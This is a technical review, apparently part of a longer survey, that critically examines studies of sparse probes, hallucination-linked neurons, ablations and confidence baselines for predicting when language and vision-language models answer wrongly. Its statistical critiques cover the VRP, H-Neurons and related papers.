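A penalty on squared weights shrinks every weight in a probe but rarely makes any of them exactly zero. An L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of each weight, does remove units:

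total = error on the training labels + λ Σ |w_j|

Suppose the best value of a weight w without a penalty is a, and the error grows as ½(w − a)² around it. A squared penalty, λw², gives w = a / (1 + 2λ), which is zero only if a is zero. An L1 penalty, λ|w|, moves the weight towards zero by λ, or sets it to exactly zero if a is within λ of zero. With λ = 0.1, the value in the VRP study, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and a weight of 0.08 becomes 0. The squared penalty would leave them at about 0.42 and 0.07.

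The selection becomes unstable when units are correlated. Suppose two units always have the same value and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty is the same whether one unit gets all the weight or each gets half, but the squared penalty is twice as large when one unit gets it all. Real units are rarely exact copies, so one will fit the training sample slightly better by chance, and the L1 penalty will usually favour it. Another sample could favour the other unit, so a unit with zero weight may still carry information.

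The L1 penalty also favours units with large values, because they need smaller weights to have the same effect. In LLaVA's last layer, the average value of unit 1512 differed by 27.2 between right and wrong answers, compared with about 3 for the next three units that Mann and colleagues list. They do not report how much each unit normally varies or whether they put the units on a common scale, so the larger difference may not make unit 1512 a better predictor.

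### Three claims about a small set of units

The phrase "reliability circuit" can imply three different claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| A few units are enough to predict correctness | Train a probe on those units alone, and compare it with probes on equally many random units |
| The information exists only in those units | Leave them out and train a new probe on the rest |
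| The model uses those units to answer | Change their values while the model runs, and see whether its answers change |

Suppose 100 units carry copies of a signal that predicts correctness, but the model's answer depends on other units. Any one copy would predict correctness well, but deleting it would not change any answers, and the other 99 would still predict correctness equally well. Conversely, deleting a unit that pushes every answer towards "Yes" could change answers, even if the unit contained no information about which answers are right.

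The VRP study reports a probe accuracy of 86.3% at LLaVA's layer 29, where the sparse probe selected 5.7% of the units, or about 233, many more than the five in the main ablation. The text of the May paper gives a similar share, 5–6%, for layer 31. Linear information about correctness seems weak at layer 31, since a linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.620. Neither VRP paper reports how well the five units alone predict correctness, or how well a probe works without them.

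Lee and colleagues tested small sets of hidden-state units more fully on supplied texts. They ranked the units with an L1 probe, then trained a new probe on only the highest-ranked ones. The table gives averages over their nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Units available to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 3,584 or 4,096 | 0.950 |
| Top 200 | 0.933 |
| Top 100 | 0.919 |
| Top 50 | 0.896 |
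| Random 100 | 0.840 |

The top 200 units recover 98.3% of the full AUROC, or about 96% of its advantage over chance. But 100 random units achieve about three quarters of that advantage, so a small set can predict well without being specially selected. Only 4 of the top 20 units appeared in all five rounds of cross-validation, even though any two rounds shared three quarters of their training texts.

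### Hallucination-associated neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for MLP neurons that are more active when a model gives a wrong answer. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly. GPT-4o marked the words that contained the answer. At each of those words, they measured a neuron's contribution as the length of the vector it writes, divided by the length of the whole MLP block's output:

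contribution of neuron j = |output of neuron j| / |output of all neurons|

They then trained an L1 probe to separate the answer words of wrong responses from everything else, including the other words in the same responses. The neurons with positive weights, called "H-Neurons", made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of the neurons in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues compared these neurons with equally many random ones. The table gives the range of accuracies across the six models.

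| Test questions | H-Neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 70.1–83.6% | 56.1–68.4% |
| NQ-Open (general knowledge) | 63.3–71.5% | 53.0–59.7% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 66.0–75.5% | 52.8–66.9% |
| Questions about invented things | 43.1–96.7% | 50.6–80.9% |

Within each model, the selected neurons were more accurate than the random ones in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on invented things, where the selected neurons were 43.1% accurate and the random ones 50.6%. This is good evidence that a few neurons can predict errors, but it does not show that other neurons lack the information.

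The advantage of selected neurons over random ones depends on the size of the set. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) compared selected sets of 4 to 256 neurons with 250 random sets matched in size and in the number of neurons from each layer. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average in every model and at every size. On TruthfulQA, the result varied, and a few hundred random neurons recovered much of the signal.

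In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the selection with Gemma 3 4B and checked whether the selected set was unique. They counted selected neurons whose correlation with an unselected one exceeded 0.7 in absolute value, repeated the selection on five resampled training sets, and compared the result with the top neurons under a squared penalty. Jaccard similarity is the number of neurons two sets share, divided by the number in either.

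| Questions | Neurons selected | Strongly correlated with an unselected neuron | Jaccard similarity between resamples | Also at the top under a squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Two sets of ten neurons with a Jaccard similarity of 0.47 share about six neurons. The TriviaQA and BioASQ sets shared four, and no neuron was in all three datasets' sets. Such limited overlap would be expected if the L1 penalty picks representatives from groups of similar neurons. The neurons still predicted errors, with AUROCs of 0.820 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. However, Cavus and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right in all ten samples or in none, which makes the task easier than judging ordinary answers.

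Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found similar instability in five other models. When only the random seed changed, the resulting sets of neurons had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.467.

L1 selection can be much more stable on other tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) trained sparse probes to detect machine-written text, and the units selected from different training sets had Jaccard similarities of 0.67 to 0.76. Probes restricted to the 45 to 62 most stable units had accuracies of 86.5% to 97.2%, close to the full probes' 90.5% to 98.8%. Researchers therefore need to measure stability in each case, but the VRP study does not report it for its five units.

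### Ablating five units in LLaVA

Ablation means setting chosen units to zero or another fixed value while the model runs, then checking how its behaviour changes. Mann and colleagues did this in layer 31 of LLaVA, using 200 questions.

| Units changed | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on object identification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 100.0% |
| Unit 1512 alone, set to ±100 | 54.5% | 100.0% |
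| Top five units together | 52.5% | 91.7% |
| Five random units | 54.5% | 100.0% |

Overall accuracy fell from 54.5% to 52.5%, or from 109 correct answers to 105, a net loss of four. Accuracy on object identification fell by 8.3 percentage points, from 100% to 91.7%, but neither VRP paper gives the number of such questions. The drop could be one error in 12 questions, two in 24, three in 36 or four in 48. In a larger subset it would take more than four errors, and answers to other questions would have to improve to keep the net loss at four.

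Such a small loss could easily be chance. McNemar's test uses only the answers that changed between correct and incorrect. Its p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if both directions were equally likely. In the case most favourable to the study's conclusion, four answers became wrong and none became right, which gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If six answers became wrong and two became right, the p-value would be 0.29. For one error among 12 object-identification questions, the test gives no evidence of harm.

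Even a real effect would not show that the five units track correctness, because they might instead push answers towards "Yes". Removing them would then turn some close decisions into "No", lowering accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "Yes", such as those about objects that are present, and raising it on questions whose correct answer is "No". Reporting the number of changes in each direction, separately for the two kinds of question, would test this explanation.

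One figure caption in the May paper contradicts the paper's ablation table. According to the caption, which describes the effect of removing single units, nine units account for 61.4% of "decision capacity", with a mean accuracy drop of 30.1%. The caption cites the table as support, but the table shows no effect from removing the only single unit listed. The text also reports changes of at most 0.5 points for any of the top five units, at any of six layers. A fall of 30.1 points from 54.5% would leave LLaVA at about 24%, far below chance on yes/no questions. The caption is probably wrong, since the table and the text agree.

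### Whether LLaVA is more fragile than the other models

Mann and colleagues also zeroed units in the other two models, using 100 questions for each.

| Model | Change | Accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma, layer 15 | None | 97.0% | – |
| | Top ten units | 96.3% | −0.7 |
| | 500 random units (24%) | 97.0% | 0.0 |
| | 1,000 random units (49%) | 96.0% | −1.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, layer 25 | None | 55.0% | – |
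| | 500 random units (14%) | 58.0% | +3.0 |
| | 1,000 random units (28%) | 56.0% | +1.0 |
| | 2,000 random units (56%) | 57.0% | +2.0 |
| | Whole MLP block skipped | 60.0% | +5.0 |

Removing the top ten units in Qwen2-VL did not affect accuracy. The study concludes from these results that both models tolerate the loss of about half their units, but that LLaVA is vulnerable to the loss of five.

Some of the numbers are inconsistent. With 100 questions, accuracy can change only in whole points, so 96.3% is impossible. The May paper states that all the differences for these two models are within 2 points, but its table lists changes of +3 and +5. For the skipped MLP block, the June paper gives an accuracy of 65.0% but still lists the difference as +5.0.

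The comparison also applies different standards to the models, treating a 2-point change as robustness in Qwen2-VL but as fragility in LLaVA. The larger figure of 8.3 points comes from a subset of questions that the study does not report separately for the other models. A sample of 100 is too small to show that a cut does almost no harm. Even if the cut made none of the 100 answers wrong, the true share of answers it harms could be up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

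Large random cuts may also be a mild test. Suppose 2,000 units each push the output towards "Yes" by 0.005, for a total of 10. Removing half of them leaves a total of 5, and the answer is still "Yes". LLaVA might tolerate a large random cut equally well, but neither paper reports trying one on it.

The experiments also differ in depth. Layer 31 is LLaVA's last layer, so no later layer can compensate for a deleted unit. PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL each have two layers after the one where units are deleted, and these can write new values into the zeroed units. A fair comparison of the architectures would require zeroing units in all three models at the last layer, and again two layers before it.

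The June paper describes removing the same top five units from LLaVA at layers 10, 17, 21, 27, 29 and 31, with changes of less than 1% at every layer. If all five were removed together, this would suggest that LLaVA is also robust to removing them at earlier layers, but the result for layer 31 would contradict the reported loss of 2 points. The May paper instead describes these tests as removing one unit at a time. In that case, they don't show how LLaVA responds when all five are removed together at an earlier layer.

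At the last layer, the effect of an ablation is simple to calculate. The sign of the margin between "Yes" and "No" depends on a sum with one term per unit:

u · h = u_1 h_1 + u_2 h_2 + … + u_4096 h_4096

Zeroing five units removes five terms from the sum that decides between "Yes" and "No". If the sum is 0.3 in favour of "Yes" and the five terms contribute 0.5, the new sum is −0.2 and the answer becomes "No". The answer can therefore change because the original decision was close, even if the five units do not form a circuit.

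The same arithmetic makes the single-unit and joint results hard to reconcile. Mann and colleagues report that setting any one of the five units to ±100 had no effect on accuracy. For a unit with a value of 3, one of those two settings shifts the sum against the current answer by about 34 times the unit's original contribution. If the answer stays the same, that contribution must be less than 1/34 of the answer's lead. Five such units contribute less than 15% of the lead, so zeroing them together could not change the answer. It could do so only if the five values averaged more than 25 in absolute size, but the papers don't report the values. The single-unit changes may also have altered some answers, with gains and losses in accuracy cancelling out.

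In *FLIP*, Juanico and Atienza show that the effect of an intervention on a vision-language model can depend heavily on where it is applied. They took the final hidden state after normalization and raised every entry below a chosen floor to that floor. A low floor had little effect, a moderate one improved object detection and reduced counting errors, and a high one damaged performance. Intervening on the last block's output just before normalization did not reproduce the improvement. If one normalization step can matter this much, ablations at different depths in different models are a poor basis for comparing architectures.

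The labels "late fusion" and "early fusion" do not explain the contrast either, since all three models feed image tokens into the decoder in much the same way. Only one model is labelled late fusion, so any real difference could also come from its training data, size or depth. The June paper's advice to favour early-fusion designs for robustness therefore has little support.

### Interventions with matched controls

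Gao and colleagues tested the influence of H-Neurons by multiplying their activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give up correct answers when challenged, and comply with harmful requests. The researchers interpret this as a general tendency towards over-compliance. These results concern compliance, not the accuracy of ordinary answers. The account of the experiments includes no comparison with scaling equally many random neurons, so part of the effect could come from disturbing the network in general.

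Cavus and colleagues did include random neurons from the same layers. They measured accuracy on 500 held-out questions with five random seeds.

| Model and questions | Unmodified | Selected neurons zeroed | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

McNemar's test found a significant difference between zeroing the selected neurons and leaving the model unmodified. They conclude from this that the selected neurons have a causal effect beyond random ones, but the test does not compare the two groups. On TriviaQA, zeroing random neurons accounts for 1.4 of the 2.4 points lost. On BioASQ, it moved accuracy by 1.8 points in the other direction, twice as much as zeroing the selected neurons did.

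Zeroing the neurons also lowered accuracy, whereas removing a cause of hallucination should raise it. Accuracy may have fallen because Cavus and colleagues included neurons with negative weights, which are associated with correct answers. Gao and colleagues intervened only on neurons with positive weights.

Other controlled tests found little or no specific effect. Vaddi and Vaddi zeroed the selected neurons in three models, using 200 held-out questions per subject area. The hallucination rate changed by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), and tripling the neurons' activity changed it by 0.06 points. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) tested medical questions and found that intervening on random neurons changed the output by 0.008, while intervening on selected neurons changed it by only 0.0042 more. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.0002 to 0.0096, includes zero. These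 neurons can therefore help predict errors even if changing them hardly affects how many errors the model makes. Lee and colleagues similarly note that a few neurons might cause hallucinations while many others merely reflect them, and that a probe can use both kinds.

A better control for LLaVA would replace the single comparison with hundreds of random sets of five units from layer 31. Each set should match the selected units in typical size, because zeroing a unit with a large value disturbs the hidden state more. Cavus and colleagues also propose drawing controls from units that correlate strongly with the selected ones. If removing those units had the same effect, the selected units would not be uniquely important. Testing more questions would also help. At the observed rate of one net loss per 50 questions, 300 questions would give six net losses, and the p-value would be 0.03 if all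 the changes went in the same direction.

A control should also check that the model still produces usable output. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) repeated its random ablation five times and measured how often the model's output kept the required format. The rate was 100% after suppressing the selected neurons and 97% after suppressing random ones, so broken formatting could not explain a change in the rate of false citations.

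### What activation patching would add

Zeroing a unit, or setting it to 100, can create a hidden state that the model would never produce on its own. A changed answer may then reflect the model's response to that unusual state. Activation patching avoids much of this problem by copying in values from another real run. Mann and colleagues suggest it as a way to improve their causal evidence.

For LLaVA, researchers could take a photograph of a chair and an edited copy without it, ask the model whether each image contains a chair, and keep the pairs for which it correctly answers "Yes" and "No". Copying the five units' values from the run on the edited image into the run on the original would show whether those units can change the answer. Copying all the units except those five would show whether the answer can change without them. Wiegreffe and colleagues obtained clear results in text models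 by patching the whole hidden state. Doing the same at each layer of LLaVA would show where the decision becomes fixed, and researchers could then try to narrow it down to a few units.

Patching between two correct runs would test only whether the units carry the answer. To test for a link with correctness, researchers would need pairs of runs in which the model gives the same answer but is right in only one, such as a true and a false "Yes". If the five units help determine whether the model answers correctly, copying their values from the true "Yes" run should leave that answer in place when the object is present, but copying values from correct "No" runs should change false "Yes" answers to "No" more often than true ones. If it changed both equally often, the units would carry the answer but no further information about whether it is right.

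## What hidden states add to the model's own confidence

A model already computes the probability of its own answer, and that probability often predicts correctness to some degree. A probe requires access to the hidden states and a set of answers already marked right or wrong, so it is worth using only if it predicts errors that the model's confidence and choice of answer do not. The high probe AUROCs in the VRP study don't show whether probes do this, since a probe could reach a high AUROC by recovering confidence or by detecting which answer the model gave.

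### Why a probe may only recover the output

The model computes its output probabilities from the last hidden state alone, so that state determines the answer, its probability and the rest of the output distribution. A probe on this state therefore has access to all the information about correctness that the output contains. If confidence and the choice of answer are related to correctness, the probe can predict correctness well without finding any information beyond what is in the output.

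How easily a probe recovers the model's confidence depends on whether the probe is linear or an MLP. On a yes/no question, a linear probe can approximate the margin of "Yes" over "No", because that margin depends mainly on one direction in the hidden state. But confidence depends on the margin's absolute value, so a linear probe that gives confident "Yes" answers high scores will give confident "No" answers low ones. An MLP probe can learn to give both high scores.

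This argument shows only that a probe may be redundant. The last hidden state can contain information that the output lacks, though not the reverse. A yes/no answer from LLaVA depends on one direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and information about correctness could lie along others. Earlier layers could also contain information that later layers discard. How much of this information a probe can extract has to be measured.

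### What the answer alone predicts on POPE

Suppose a model answers 1,000 POPE-style questions, half about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent.

| Object | Model says "Yes" | Model says "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 480 (right) | 20 (wrong) |
| Absent | 150 (wrong) | 350 (right) |

The model is right 95% of the time when it answers "No" but only 76% of the time when it answers "Yes". A probe that had learned only to detect "No" could therefore predict correctness better than chance, by scoring every "No" as 1 and every "Yes" as 0. The 830 right answers and 170 wrong ones form 141,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 52,500 of these pairs and lower in 9,600, and the other 79,000 are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUROC of 92,000/141,100, or about 0.65.

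When half the objects are present, the answer alone can predict correctness with an AUROC of at most 0.75, and it approaches that value only if the model makes very few errors and all of them are false "Yes" answers. The VRP probes for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL reach 0.956 and 0.971, so they must use information beyond the answer. This is less certain for PaliGemma, whose probe reaches 0.738. At the 12.9% error rate that Neuhaus and Hein measured for PaliGemma on the original POPE labels, the answer alone could reach 0.71 if every error were a false "Yes".

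Computing the AUROC separately within "Yes" answers and within "No" answers solves this problem. The crude readout gets an AUROC of 0.5 in each group because it gives every answer in the group the same score. A "Yes" answer is correct when the object is present, so a probe that succeeds within the "Yes" group is using evidence about the object that the answer itself does not reveal.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, give a formula that connects the two kinds of comparison:

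AUROC = w · A_same + (1 − w) · A_cross

Here w is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are the same, A_same is the AUROC on those pairs, and A_cross is the AUROC on the rest. In the example, w is 0.56, and the crude readout has an A_same of 0.5 and an A_cross of 0.85. Even if a probe correctly ranked every pair with different answers, it would need an A_same of at least 0.92 to reach an overall AUROC of 0.956 on these questions.

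Mann and colleagues do not report separate AUROCs for "Yes" and "No" answers in the May paper, or how many of the errors were false "Yes" answers. Their test set is also small for estimating separate AUROCs. A fifth of the questions in the example would include 30 wrong "Yes" answers but only four wrong "No" answers, so the AUROC for "No" answers would be very imprecise.

A probe that predicts correctness well among the "Yes" answers alone, or among the "No" answers alone, may still be measuring only the model's confidence. It could rank the "Yes" answers by how far the score for "Yes" exceeded the score for "No", which the output already shows. A study therefore has to compare the probe with confidence within each group as well.

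### Whether confidence is really near chance on POPE

In the VRP study, output confidence predicted correctness on POPE with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.55, much lower than the probes. This gap doesn't prove that the probes recover more than confidence, because an AUROC over all questions can hide a useful confidence signal when a model is more confident in one answer than in the other.

Suppose the model in the example is always more confident when it says "Yes" than when it says "No", and that its confidence has an AUROC of 0.80 within each group of answers. Every wrong "Yes" outranks every right "No", so A_cross is 0.15 and the overall AUROC is 0.52. Ranking all "No" answers above all "Yes" answers, and using confidence only to order answers within each group, would raise the overall AUROC to 0.82. A fairer baseline for the VRP probes would therefore be a small classifier that receives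 both the answer and its confidence.

The study's results for repeated sampling give another reason to doubt the recorded confidence. Self-consistency, the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one, had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81 on POPE. But on a one-word yes/no question, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" determine both the model's confidence and how often its samples agree. Mann and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which raises the probability of the likelier answer (from 70% to 77%, for example) but doesn't change how the questions rank by confidence. Ten samples should therefore give a coarser version of confidence, with a similar AUROC. The gap of about 0.25 between the two AUROCs suggests that the recorded confidence measured something else, such as the probability of one particular spelling of the answer.

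Scores on this benchmark can depend heavily on which tokens are used to read "yes" or "no" from a model's output. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) compared several choices using F1, which combines the share of "Yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects the model finds. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial questions, F1 was 0.761 with one pair of tokens and 0.822 with a larger set. For a LLaVA-1.6 model with a different vocabulary, the same pair gave 0.667, the score of a model that always says "Yes", while the right tokens gave 0.852. The paper examined only answers, but choosing the wrong tokens would also affect measured confidence.

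Other measurements make the near-chance result plausible for LLaVA but surprising for Qwen2-VL. *TruthLens* (2026) tested output entropy on CLEVR, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.45 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, slightly worse than chance, but 0.89 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.90 for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. On POPE itself, Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested seven readouts in four newer models, and the median AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.80 across the models. The seven readouts include probes as well as token probability, so this range does not measure confidence alone.

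Confidence also predicted correctness well elsewhere in the VRP study, with an AUROC of 0.892 on VQAv2 for both PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. In text-only models, *The First Token Knows* (2026) used a confidence measure based on the answer's first token and obtained an average AUROC of 0.820 on two sets of factual questions. Confidence is therefore not generally near chance in these models, and the probes' lead of 0.18 to 0.44 over confidence on POPE probably overstates what they add.

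### Removing confidence from a probe's signal

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal remains after accounting for the model's confidence. The study covers text-only models, and its main target is per-token loss on Wikipedia text, not the correctness of answers. The loss at each position is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

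The main measure is a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two quantities after removing what a third explains. If r_pl is the correlation between probe score and loss, r_pc the one between probe score and confidence, and r_lc the one between loss and confidence, then:

partial correlation = (r_pl − r_pc · r_lc) / √((1 − r_pc²)(1 − r_lc²))

Suppose the probe score correlates at 0.5 with loss and −0.6 with confidence, and loss correlates at −0.7 with confidence. Controlling for confidence, the partial correlation between probe score and loss is (0.5 − 0.42)/0.57, or 0.14, so confidence accounts for most of the original correlation of 0.5.

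Carmichael applied this to ranks instead of raw values and controlled for both the highest output probability and the length of the hidden-state vector. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation between probe score and loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, the controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%).

Controlling for features of the output beyond the highest probability removes more of the signal. When Carmichael also controlled for the entropy of the output distribution, the correlation for GPT-2 fell further, to 0.211. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation fell from 0.650 with no controls to 0.240 with the standard ones, and to 0.103 when entropy was added, about a sixth of the raw correlation.

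The output-controlled residual is a stricter measure that also accounts for features missing from the list of controls. Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict the loss from the last layer's hidden state and controlled for its predictions too. Any remaining correlation comes from information in a middle layer that the network did not extract from the last one. For GPT-2 this residual was 0.140, about half the partial correlation. On Qwen2.5-7B, making the network larger did not change the result. This is the study's best evidence that middle layers contain information beyond the output, although a different kind of predictor might extract more from the last layer.

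The 60.3% figure does not apply to answer correctness. Loss and confidence are closely related because both are computed from the same output distribution. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.99, the loss must be either almost zero or at least 4.6, and it will usually be almost zero. Confidence has no such built-in link to whether an answer about a photograph is right.

Carmichael also found that the signal can disappear during training. In Pythia, a family of open models with a shared training recipe and public checkpoints, three of the nine models had partial correlations of only 0.100 to 0.106. All three have 24 layers and 16 attention heads. The other six models had partial correlations of 0.208 to 0.382. The table follows one model that kept the signal (1B, with 16 layers and 8 heads) and one that lost it (1.4B).

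| Training step | 1B: partial correlation | 1B: output-controlled residual | 1.4B: partial correlation | 1.4B: output-controlled residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 0.079 | 0.297 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.099 | 0.314 | 0.113 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.023 | 0.123 | 0.019 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.122 | 0.113 | 0.011 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.133 | 0.214 | 0.092 |
| 143,000 | 0.246 | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.003 |

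The 1.4B model ended up better at predicting text than the 1B model, so a more capable model can be harder to monitor in this way. The cause is less clear than the paper's title implies. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so it is impossible to tell whether depth, the number of heads or their combination is responsible. The 1.4B model's signal also recovered temporarily at step 64,000. The training recipe must matter too, because Mistral 7B had a partial correlation of 0.313 and Llama 3.1 8B had one of 0.093, even though both models have the same number of layers, number of heads and hidden state length.

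To test the probes' practical value, Carmichael applied them, without retraining, to answers from three instruction-tuned models on reading comprehension, medical exam questions and TruthfulQA. The probe and output confidence each flagged the 20% of answers they ranked least reliable. Carmichael summarizes the result as the probe catching about one in eight of the confident errors that output confidence misses. More precisely, the errors that only the probe flagged made up 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, and 4.1% and 6.6% in the other two.

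Flagging answers at random could do about as well. If confidence catches 35% of the errors, randomly flagging 20% of all answers would catch a fifth of the remaining 65%, or 13% of all errors. Carmichael calculated the same 13% baseline for GPT-2's per-token errors, where the probe reached 14.9%, but did not calculate one for the question-answering tasks. On the TruthfulQA answers that were wrong but confident, the probes had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57. The residual signal in per-token loss therefore seems of little use for finding confident factual errors.

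### Adding hidden states to a strong baseline

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured added value directly, with wrong answers as the target. They built an error detector without hidden states, added a hidden-state probe, and recorded the change in AUROC. The baseline combined five kinds of information:

- the answer itself
- its surface form, such as its length
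- its text
- token probabilities, agreement between repeated samples and similar signals
- the prompt

A separate logistic regression scored each kind, and another combined the five scores. The full detector also used a score from a probe on a layer about 70% of the way through the model.

Both tasks come from cybersecurity. In the open-ended task, the model names the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and the answer counts as wrong if it contains an identifier that does not exist. The other task is a multiple-choice exam. The last column of the table shows the gain as a fraction of the gap between the baseline and a perfect AUROC of 1.

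| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain | Share of remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 24% |

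All four 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, so the hidden states added something. But the probe scored highest on the identifier task, where it added least. Its AUROC for Qwen's identifiers was 0.9438, while a classifier that saw only the identifier reached 0.9826. The same identifiers kept recurring, so this classifier could largely learn which ones exist. On the multiple-choice task, the letter Qwen chose predicted correctness no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.488.

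The raw gains exaggerate the difference between the tasks, because a baseline of 0.9889 can improve by at most 0.0111. As a share of the possible improvement, Qwen's gains on the two tasks are nearly the same.

Li and colleagues could not properly test the classifiers on unseen identifiers because shared prompts and identifiers linked 99% of the records into one group. As a partial substitute, they divided the identifiers into five blocks and tested on each block after training on the other four. They judged each answer only by its identifiers in the test block. The baseline fell to 0.809, hidden states alone reached 0.832, and the gain rose to 0.0285. This suggests hidden states are more useful when a detector cannot rely on having seen the same answer before.

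The gain also depends heavily on the strength of the baseline. When Li and colleagues removed the token probabilities and sampling signals from the multiple-choice detectors, the gain rose to 0.257 for Qwen and 0.222 for Llama. The full detectors became less accurate, but the baselines fell further, to 0.568 and 0.560. The VRP comparison on POPE also uses a weak baseline, comparing a trained probe with a single score that was barely better than chance.

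Without hidden states, Qwen's token probabilities and sampling statistics had an AUROC of 0.826, almost the same as the 0.829 for hidden states alone. Combining them with hidden states gave a better detector than either alone, so the two kinds of information overlap only partly.

Some of Llama's larger gain came from an incomplete baseline, which included only the text of the chosen option. Qwen usually replied with a single letter, while Llama wrote an explanation with a median length of 886 characters. Adding the full response raised Llama's baseline to 0.769 and cut the gain from hidden states from 0.0596 to 0.0387, so the response text accounted for about a third of their apparent contribution.

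These results cover two models, one layer, and mostly linear probes. A better probe could add more, but this is not guaranteed. Li and colleagues turned each of Qwen's identifiers into a separate statement about its existence and probed the model's hidden states for that statement. The AUROC of hidden states alone rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain over the baseline rose only to 0.0043.

### Hidden factual knowledge

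Work on factual recall makes a stronger case for hidden states. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers to a question about that fact. For a given scoring method, they take every pair of one right and one wrong answer to the same question:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

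External scoring methods can use only the model's output probabilities, while internal methods can use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method's average K is higher than every external method's by more than chance would explain.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B has to name the company that makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. P(True) is the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct.

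| Proposed answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

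The model would answer "BMW" about three times in four, but the probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones.

Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used a language model to grade them, and added the reference answer if it was not among them. Their probe was a linear classifier on the hidden state after the question and the proposed answer. To stop it from learning the facts themselves, they kept the people, companies and works in the test questions out of its training set.

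The probe's average K was higher than that of the best external method for all three main models and all four types of question. The average relative gap was 40% (for example, a K of 0.70 instead of 0.50). It was 14% for Llama-3-8B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 57% for Gemma-2-9B. In a smaller test of Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5%. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

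A large gap in K is compatible with the small gains Li and colleagues found, because K compares different answers to the same question, while an error detector has to compare answers to different questions. A probe can be perfect at the first task and useless at the second. Suppose a probe gives the right answer 0.9 and the wrong answer 0.8 on one question, and gives them 0.3 and 0.2 on another. K is 1 for both questions. But if the model answers the first question wrongly and the second correctly, the probe scores its wrong answer (0.8) above its right answer (0.3).

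The two studies also used different baselines. Gekhman and colleagues compared a probe trained on correctness labels with each of three untrained output scores separately, while Li and colleagues trained a classifier on many output signals. A trained combination of output scores would have been a harder test of hidden knowledge, which by definition requires the probe to beat every possible external method. P(True) was the best of the three external scores in every setting, and Llama's gap was small mainly because P(True) worked well for it. Part of the knowledge that looks hidden when one considers only the answers a model is likely to generate can therefore be recovered by asking the model to check a proposed answer.

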